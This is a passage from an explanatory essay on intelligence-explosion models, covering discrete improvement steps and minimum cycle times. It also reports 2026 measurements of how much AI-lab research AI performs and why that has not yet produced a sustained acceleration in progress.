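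The capability estimate assumes that whether AI can do a task depends only on how long the task takes a person. OpenAI's records contradict this, since its agents' success varies widely between kinds of task of similar length. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, which makes it too favorable to an explosion. Two other simplifications have the opposite effect, because AI never takes over every task in the model, and superhuman judgment about which research to pursue counts only as a gain in efficiency.

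### The shortest possible cycle

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* replaces the equation with a series of steps:

A(next) = A + f(A)

Suppose A starts at 1 and each step adds f(A) = A², so the next values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. With one step a year, A grows far faster than exponentially but is finite on every date. If A instead grows continuously at a rate of A² per year, it becomes infinite after one year. However much A gains in each step, it can become infinite at a finite date only if infinitely many steps happen before then, so the length of a step must shrink towards zero.

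The time each step takes must also shrink fast enough for the total to be finite. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on add up to an unlimited total, while steps of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years. The speed argument meets this requirement because each step takes half as long as the one before.

In practice, each step of AI improvement probably takes some minimum amount of time. New chip-making equipment can take decades to develop, and a large training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but such changes probably stop producing gains if the model itself stays the same. Eth and Davidson reply that better software can shorten training. If it makes training 30 times more efficient, a company can train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. This works for a while, but nobody has shown that training time could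 keep shrinking to zero.

Suppose the AI engineers in the speed argument could never finish a doubling in less than three months. Their doublings would take two years, one year, six months, and then three months each. Growth would accelerate for three and a half years and then settle at 16-fold a year, or eight doublings in the time Moore's law takes for one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a similar path as plausible, in which progress is exponential at human speed, accelerates while AI takes over, becomes a faster exponential at machine speed, and eventually plateaus.

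On this path, growth is faster than exponential only during the transition. That is a strong objection to predictions that capability will become infinite, but the gap between AI and people could still grow very large. If AI made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Measurements from 2026

AI companies now report how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic put the share that Claude "leads" at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. To calculate this, it sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings, which Anthropic made using its own models.

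Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. The two findings are compatible. If AI could do 26% of research tasks and people had to do the rest, Tadepalli's formula would limit research output to 1.35 times the human level with σ = 0, and to 2.2 times with σ = 0.61, even with unlimited computing power for AI labor. The real gain should be smaller, because that power is limited and people still supervise the work Claude leads. The same formula implies that gains would come much faster later. With σ = 0.61, raising the share from 26% to 90% would lift the limit from 2.2 to 370 times the human level.

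In September 2026, Tom Cunningham and colleagues similarly concluded in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

To show that AI was sustaining an acceleration in progress, a company would have to separate AI's contribution from the effects of more staff and more compute. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, and the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. Either could speed up progress without AI doing any of the research.
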